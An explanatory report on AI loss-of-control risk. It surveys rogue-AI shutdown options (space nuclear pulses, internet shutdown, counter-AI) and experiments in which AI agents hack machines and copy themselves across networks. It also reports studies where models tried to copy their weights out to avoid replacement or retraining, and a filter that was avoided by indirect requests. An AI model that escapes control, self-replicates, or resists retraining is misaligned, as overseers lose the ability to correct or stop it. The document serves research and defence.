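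*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which the United States loses its farms but keeps its industry. With some warning, it seems feasible to feed the country, mainly by using natural gas to grow edible bacteria in factories. Industry can therefore partly replace farming, and the ALLFED estimates suggest that some farming can continue without industry, but losing both would be far worse than losing either one.

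In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) cites this kind of food research and complains that no government has acted on it. He thinks food is probably the easiest place to start preparing, because researchers have already done much of the groundwork. Good preparation would lower the share of people who die in an outage of any given length, so an attacker would have to be more capable to cause a global catastrophe.

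### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the US research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this. It set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and considered only whether it could succeed.

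The team examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** The team thought that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.
- **Disease.** The team couldn't rule this out. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
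- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise their production on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

The study treated infrastructure mainly as something the AI would need, and long blackouts weren't among the three routes. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people to maintain it. Hacking could help with the second and perhaps the third, but it wouldn't do the physical repairs, such as fixing a power station, that the fourth would require. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes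 the report as saying that after enough deaths from disease, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

RAND set a very demanding standard. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us", so an AI could kill billions of people without contradicting the study. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that an AI could take control with far fewer deaths and then take its time killing everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender.

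This is a fair objection to the study's focus on extinction, but the example has limits. German troops were already in the Netherlands and could occupy it, and the occupation ended after five years. An AI that could only cause blackouts would have no comparable way to govern people who had stopped resisting, let alone permanently.

### Three drastic ways to stop a rogue AI

In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents that also controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack, because other countries' responses would depend on it. The scenario assumed the AI had these abilities, so the exercise is evidence about how officials might react, not about whether such an attack is possible.

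Segerie had argued that governments could stop a self-copying AI only by turning off the internet, which would eventually starve the cities. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed an internet shutdown and two other options. He assumed an extreme case in which the AI threatened humanity and had spread, or would soon spread, around the world, and the United States had to act quickly and alone.

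The first option is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that their pulses damage the electronics the AI runs on. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses would also wreck power grids, which Graham thought might kill most Americans. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

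The second option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. Interfering with traffic systems would need control of large network companies around the world. Disabling the directory might be more practical, but stored copies would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory. Physical disconnection could disrupt most traffic but never all of it, because there are too many alternative connections. None of these measures would remove the AI from machines it had already reached, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

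The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. One kind of program would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work, but they don't exist yet and could get out of control. The defenders would have one large advantage, because they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to "scrounge for resources".

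Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. This partly supports Segerie, because an internet shutdown would be extremely costly and might not work. But Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, and he says that if people can locate the AI, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. His study therefore doesn't show that governments would have to choose between a spreading AI and a global shutdown.

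### Smaller measures

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they interrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre, such as monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of networks. Class 2 measures shut down power and production over a wide area, which he expects would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He argues that governments should use each class only when the AI threatens about as much damage as the response would cause.

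The claim about starving cities applies mainly to Class 2, and perhaps to a long, unplanned version of Class 1. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital systems for days could severely disrupt supply chains, but he doesn't model how many people would die. Water pumps and lorries can run without the internet if their operators have prepared for it. Orders, payments and deliveries would be harder, though Maersk's staff kept cargo moving by hand after NotPetya. With three days of food in a city, the outcome would depend on how quickly people could organise food deliveries without digital systems.

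A Class 1 response could also take away most of an AI's computing power without targeting homes or shops. Hijacked home computers could run very few copies of the AI, so shutting down or inspecting the data centres where it was running would slow it enormously, even if some copies survived elsewhere. This would still be expensive, because hospitals, banks and shops also use data centres, and countries would need to cooperate.

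Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point from the companies' side. A strong AI system runs across many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop it. Companies are instead building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. These defences work best before an AI leaves the company's own machines. This is one reason Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to help protect model weights from theft.

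Deleting every copy of the AI would be harder than containing it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once people relax their controls. He admits that such an AI might run very slowly. But he thinks people could begin to recover while some copies survived, provided those copies couldn't act freely. By this standard, even if Segerie is right that nobody can delete every copy, he could be wrong that the process is beyond human control.

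### The attacker needs electricity too

According to Gruetzemacher, an AI would need data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution to operate worldwide. An AI that shut down a country's grid would soon shut down its data centres too. Many have backup generators, but these typically hold only a day or two of fuel, and new deliveries would depend on roads, pumps and people that the blackout would have disrupted.

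An AI could therefore keep undoing engineers' repairs only while its own copies had power and a connection to the systems under repair. It could attack one country from servers in another, but the more countries it blacked out, the fewer servers it would have left. Engineers could also restart parts of the grid by hand and keep them off the internet.

An AI that didn't need to survive could do all its damage in one day by breaking equipment that is slow to replace, so its dependence on electricity wouldn't stop it. But the attack would have to succeed at a huge number of sites in several large countries almost simultaneously, before anyone had learned from the first failures.

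An AI with long-term aims might try to cut off people's electricity while keeping its own. It would then need to control the grid precisely, and people could look for it in the few places that still had electricity. Gruetzemacher recommends that large power systems keep manual shutdown switches that hackers cannot bypass. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on designing practical safeguards for infrastructure, even against a superintelligence.

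People need electricity more urgently than the AI does, however. A copy of the AI stops running when it loses power, but its files can sit undamaged on a disk for years, while people die if they lose water or medicine supplies that depend on electricity. A long outage would therefore favor the AI, unless people could restore power to homes, hospitals and waterworks while keeping it from the machines where the AI might restart.

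## Laboratory experiments in which AI systems copied themselves

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher both start from an AI that has already spread around the world. Researchers can more easily study whether an AI could begin to spread, because they can test this on a small, sealed-off network. In the earliest experiments, an AI copied itself onto a machine it could already access. By mid-2026, researchers had built AI agents that broke into one machine after another and copied themselves onto each.

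### Copying without breaking in

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 made a running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90 per cent. Both models had about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up their weights. Air and colleagues write that in Pan and colleagues' 2025 paper, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70 per cent of trials.

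These agents already had access to the place where the copy would go, so they didn't have to break in. They had to find the right files, copy them, start the program and check that it ran, which is routine work for a system administrator. Several international statements on AI safety had named self-replication as a red line that AI should not cross. If this kind of copying counts as self-replication, models crossed that line in 2024, and they weren't the best models of that year. No disaster followed, so the ability to copy itself in this way is probably a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

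In 2025, AISI tested a wider range of skills with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that covers AISI's four parts of replication. Models were good at tasks such as using a cloud computing company's website, but they struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep them running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, but a task counted as passed if any one of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent attempts would score about 50 per cent by this method.

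The AI Security Institute was careful not to claim that a model that passed every task could replicate from start to finish. Small failure rates add up, so a model with a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of ten steps would complete all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. Air and colleagues report that scores on the institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. That was fast progress on the separate parts, but nobody had yet shown an AI breaking into a machine and then copying itself there.

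### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. Each run used two simulated machines. One held the agent and the files to copy, and the other ran a website with a single security flaw that the researchers had planted. They told the agent to break into the second machine, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copied model. They then left the agent alone. A run counted as a success only if the copied model answered requests.

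| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 runs | 6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 |
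| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33 per cent |

Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models' weights are on guarded company servers, so the researchers gave those models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, to copy. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well a leading model can install another developer's open-weight model on a hacked server. The experiment did not test whether Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic, which it would have to do before it could spread itself.

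GPT-5.4 also had a harder job than the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which makes their matching results less striking. GPT-5.4 had to move 119 gigabytes and run a model that needs two GPUs, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller files and needed only one GPU.

Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs and Opus 4.5 in all 37, but they could rarely get the copied model to answer. Opus 4.6 took control about as often and left a working copy on 29 of the 35 machines it controlled. In the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the models improved mostly at installing software and fixing whatever went wrong, which a competent technician can do. For the Qwen models, Air and colleagues attributed most failures in the later steps to file transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room to keep track of their work.

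The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of its 82, so their success rates over all runs were 7 and 15 per cent. The rates without refusals are more useful for judging ability. The refusals were inconsistent and often depended on how the researchers worded the request.

### A chain across four countries

A worm's copies must be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first one with a single instruction. It broke into the second computer and launched a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third computer, and the next copy to the fourth, with a different flaw to find each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers ended it. One completed chain shows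 that this is possible, but not how often it would work.

The larger Qwen3.5-122B gives a better idea of that, because the researchers tested each link in its chain many times. It succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The copies had identical weights and kept most of their ability, so the decline may be due largely to the different targets. If each copy had only one try, the chance of completing all three hops would be

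0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. A worm like that would die out almost immediately, because each copy would produce far less than one new copy on average.

Retries change this a great deal. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Applied to the measured rates, this gives:

| Attempts allowed at each hop | First hop | Second hop | Third hop | All three |
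| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 per cent | 9 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 5 | 65 per cent | 38 per cent | 27 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 10 | 88 per cent | 61 per cent | 46 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 20 | 99 per cent | 85 per cent | 71 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 50 | over 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |

A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments, so 20 attempts might take 10 to 20 hours. That is very slow compared with Code Red, but well within the 10 days that a typical company takes to notice an intruder. This calculation probably overstates the worm's chances, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons and a clumsy attempt might alert somebody.

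### How soft the targets were

Air and colleagues left out the defences a real company would have, and made the task easier in other ways. Each website stored login details for the machine it ran on, which real websites rarely do. The researchers gave the agents their target's address, so the agents didn't have to search for a target, and every target had the chips needed to run a copy.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside expert who tests companies' security by attacking it, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thinks the research has value but expects the results to look much less frightening at a company with even a medium level of monitoring. An expert told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and that copying something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was not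 currently feasible.

That last point is strong for the largest models. The point about suspicious traffic is weaker for the targets that would matter most. As Air and colleagues point out, organisations that own powerful GPUs often use them for AI, so large model files and busy GPUs are normal there. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, was much more alarmed than the critics, saying the world was "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment supports only part of this claim. It shows that an AI can do the rest of the copying once it has a way into a suitable machine, but not how many suitable machines it could get into.

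### A worm that kept trying

Guan and colleagues, most of them in Toronto, gave their AI worm more targets and much more time. In June 2026 they reported 15 separate runs in a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They planted common kinds of security flaws in the machines, started a single agent and left it alone for seven days.

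The agent used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. Only five of the 33 machines had a GPU, but copies on the others could query a model running elsewhere in the network. The worm could therefore spread to devices far too weak to run the model. This makes the shortage of suitable chips less of a barrier than in Palisade's experiment, although copies on weak devices must stay connected to a machine that runs the model.

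On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took control of 23.1 machines and put a working copy on 20.4 of them, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The longest chains of copies ran to seven generations from the original. Guan and colleagues checked the machines directly, because a copy could have altered the worm's own logs.

The worm did this with a model that often failed. It found the right flaw in 82 per cent of attempts but took control in only 44 per cent. Two-thirds of the failures to take control came from mistakes in its attack code, often after it had chosen a sensible approach. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88 per cent of the time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37 per cent.

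Having many copies made up for much of this. When one copy failed to take over a machine, others later tried the same machine from scratch. If each attempt had an independent 37 per cent chance of success, three attempts would have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and five would have a 90 per cent chance. Passwords found on one machine also sometimes opened another, so additional copies gave the worm access that a cleverer single agent might have lacked. This is the strongest experimental evidence that many copies of a mediocre AI can do what one copy usually can't.

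On average, nearly 13 of the 33 machines never received a copy, and the worm's growth slowed as only the difficult machines remained. If every attempt on every machine had had a 37 per cent chance of success, a week of retries should have spread the worm to almost the whole network. The chance on the remaining machines must therefore have been much lower, perhaps close to zero on some. Retries can make up for bad luck and careless errors, but they do little when every copy lacks the same skill. More copies would have reached the easier machines sooner, but the worm would probably have needed a better model or better tools to reach the rest.

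Some of the worm's ability also came from its makers. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install the worm's software by itself, so Guan and colleagues built tools that did most of the installation. Their harness also supplied technical information that a small model lacks. A criminal group would have to do similar engineering, though only once. The researchers have kept the worm's code and important details of its design private.

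Three other machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. When the agents received published information about these flaws, they took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that could turn a public warning into an attack within days would leave owners far less time to install a patch than the months they had before WannaCry and NotPetya.

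### How much the Toronto test made easier

Every machine in the network had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. On a real network, the worm would have to find vulnerable machines among many it could not exploit, while people looked for it. Guan and colleagues also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a determined attacker's version might be harder to notice.

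In the main runs, all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so the worm didn't need to get its model working on a captured machine before it could continue. When the researchers tested that step separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They think the shared pool didn't increase the number of machines the worm reached, but may have made it spread faster.

In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who wasn't directly involved in the work, calls it a "wake-up call" and wants researchers to develop defences as soon as possible. Judging by the experiment, ordinary measures might stop a large share of such attacks. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into isolated parts, and they suggest adapting the worm to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them.

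The Toronto worm differs from an earlier kind of AI worm, which Cohen and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. The earlier worm was a piece of text that spread between AI email assistants by getting each one to pass it on. No AI planned the attack. This kind of worm doesn't need its own model weights or GPUs, but it can spread only through applications that use AI.

### Fifteen television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether an AI worm could spread without powerful computers. They warned that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They based this on three separate tests and a forecast.

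In one test, a small model with 9 billion parameters got another model working on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. This skill is useful for a worm that has to work with whatever devices it finds, and conventional worms don't have it.

Another test used 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split the model across the boxes. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute, which is slower than most people type. People set up this arrangement by hand, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

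Only the remaining test involved spreading. The researchers placed an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and told it to copy itself to the others. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the test that completed every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them.

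GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either, because the simulated devices were too small to run it. It directed the worm from a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion parameters on the devices. The devices also had an open connection that required no login. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers' caveats that the open connection makes the result an upper bound and that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

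The warning therefore combines events that happened separately. Nobody has shown a small model breaking into a household device, running there and spreading to the next one. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, and they think small replicators may be possible soon after that. But reaching that level means doing well on their simplified test, whereas a real device might require a login.

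Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the findings. According to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), he complained that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the machines had no login. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate its headline claim. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv among those who made similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw the report as a reminder to watch for thresholds in ability.

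Kurtzer is right that the worm test involved no hacking and that the headline overstates the results. His complaint about the instructions is less convincing. Telling a model to do something is a normal way to find out whether it can, and a criminal who released an AI worm would also tell it to spread.

### What a worm could do with household devices

Even if such a worm worked, it would have very little computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports Anthropic's calculation for a botnet of 2 million devices, about the peak size of a real botnet called Kimwolf. In groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would only equal that of about 40 H100 chips. OpenAI alone had more than 40,000 times as much at the end of 2025. The number of copies can therefore be very misleading, because each one would run so slowly.

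Zhou and Freeman expect the number of devices infected by the worm to take days to double. If that number doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, a worm that started on one device would take about nine weeks (21 doublings) to reach 2 million. Defenders would have far longer to respond than they had with Code Red, although many cheap devices never receive security updates and their owners may not notice the infection.

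A model small enough to run on a single device would be weaker still. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls some of his household devices. The computer has 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as one of the television boxes. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, then reported switching on a garage light that didn't exist. One amateur test doesn't prove much, but it illustrates that a model that fits on cheap hardware may still not do useful work.

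A worm like this would most plausibly become a persistent nuisance like Conficker, but it could adapt and would have no central server to seize. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, quotes the researchers' phrase for it, "digital slime mold". The worm might still do harm by attacking websites or by giving criminals a way into home networks. Those attacks depend more on the number of devices than on intelligence, and ordinary botnets already carry them out.

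### Copies that change

Natural selection cannot act on exact copies of a weight file, because they do not vary. This is a problem for Segerie's expectation that self-copying AI would evolve and become harder to remove, since Palisade's experiment produced exact copies. Exact copying is also the most practical way for a capable model to copy itself, and it takes the fewest resources. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether language models can evolve at all.

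To get variation, Hintze used tiny models and a different way of reproducing. Each model wrote a short computer program, and running that program trained a new model to write the same program. Any mistake a model made in writing the program became a mutation. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies. All the altered programs failed, because almost any change to compact code breaks it. When the program also contained text that never ran, some mutations survived there, and later generations inherited them.

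Selection improved these tiny replicators in further tests, so this kind of evolution is possible in principle, but it is much less practical for a large model. A large model that reproduced by training a new one would need billions of tokens and days of GPU time for every copy, and the new model would learn only part of what the original had learned. Hintze considers this technically and economically infeasible for now. He also points out that a language model, unlike any living organism, can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, which would end its evolution.

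Copies can improve in a simpler way, by passing on what they learn. In Anthropic's tests, small models that left notes for later copies raised their success rate at setting up a model from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, Nolan reports. The models' weights stayed the same. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues had warned in the 2023 ARC Evals report that it may become much harder to put limits on an AI's abilities once it can replicate and adapt. The notes illustrate this on a small scale, since a test of the first generation would have underestimated the later ones. But setting up a model is a repetitive task with clear error messages, and there is no sign yet that notes would help as much with evading defenders.

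### Whether an AI would try

In the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic worm tests, the researchers told the AI to spread, so the results are evidence of its ability to spread, not its inclination. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations while measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents access to a group of computers and put them under pressures that can arise in ordinary operation and might encourage them to copy themselves. More than half of the models tested tried to do so. That share is worrying, but starting another copy on computers an agent can already use is a much smaller step than breaking into somebody else's. An agent might do it simply to get its work done.

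Two studies from 2024 observed behaviour closer to an escape attempt. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning of plans to replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The size of the difference suggests that its inclination to copy itself depended heavily on what it believed about its situation. Air and colleagues think current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate, but worry that training AI to pursue long-term goals could create one, because an agent that survives longer has more time to reach its goal.

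If someone releases a worm on purpose, the model needs no such motive and only has to follow the instruction. Refusals don't reliably prevent this, even for models that companies keep on their own servers. When Hintze used Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding assistant, it wrote all the self-replicating programs in his main experiments, but when he asked it directly for such a program, its provider's content filter blocked the request.

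## Tests of AI hacking ability against human experts

The AI worms that researchers built in 2026 ran on open-weight models and attacked machines that were easy to break into. How far such a worm could spread through better-protected networks depends largely on its hacking skill, and the best closed models are much better at hacking than the models those worms used. Researchers measure this skill with single challenges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, and simulated industrial plants.

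### Single challenges

A typical single challenge is a "capture the flag" problem, a format from security contests. The organisers hide a short piece of text in a program or server with a deliberate weakness, and contestants solve the problem by retrieving the text. A computer can check the answer, so these problems are easy to turn into tests for AI.

In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions. In one of the hardest of the year, it came 25th, ahead of 93 per cent of the human competitors. The teams just above and below it ranked third and seventh in the world, though these were presumably poor results for them. GPT-5 never produced a working copy in Palisade's replication experiment, so doing well in contests doesn't guarantee success at the longer task of breaking in and installing a copy.

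AISI tests models on its own set of 95 challenges in four tiers of difficulty. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave models a success rate of about 50 per cent on apprentice-level tasks, the second-lowest tier. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

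AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on their estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then solved the six longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI had no tasks long enough to find its limit.

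Public tests are also becoming less useful as AI models reach the maximum score. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites.

The security company Irregular has a harder test, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

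| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Medium | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Hard | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. But neither solved any elite challenges, which suggests that the best human specialists may still be ahead on the hardest problems.

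### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. An attacker needs both to find a flaw in software and to exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't.

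Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, into a single index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was no better than GPT-5.5.

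The advance in finding flaws is much less certain. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported far more serious flaws than before, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a huge program.

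Users also disagreed about Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. Both assessments could be right, because earlier tools had already searched curl's code and may have left little to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and identifies more accurately which flaws are serious.

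Getting better at exploiting flaws may help a worm more than getting better at finding them. Most of the Toronto worm's failures to take over a machine came from mistakes in its attack code. A model that made fewer of these mistakes would have taken over more machines, even if it were no better at finding flaws.

### Simulated company networks

Attacking a whole network is much harder than solving one problem, because a model has to plan, combine many small successes and recover from failures. Security specialists call a simulated network for testing such attacks a cyber range.

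AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, the designers have planted a route for it to find, and nobody is defending. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

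AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its designers planted no route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two models had solved it anyway. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

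| Model | Completed runs that solved it | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The researchers gave the models a goal but no method. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

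Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a 78 per cent chance of success on each attempt would also do this about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even a 78 per cent success rate would be impressive against a network that experts had tried to secure.

The larger uncertainties come from the set-up. A network configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they effectively started with a foothold already, so the test is much better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break in from outside. AISI also tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. This matters less if someone steals a model or an AI escapes its developer's control.

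The range had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget, a better harness or a human guide could improve the models' results.

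Some news coverage compared the five hours the model spent attacking the network with the five months people had needed to build it. Those are different tasks, so a fair comparison would give human experts the same starting point and goal as the model.

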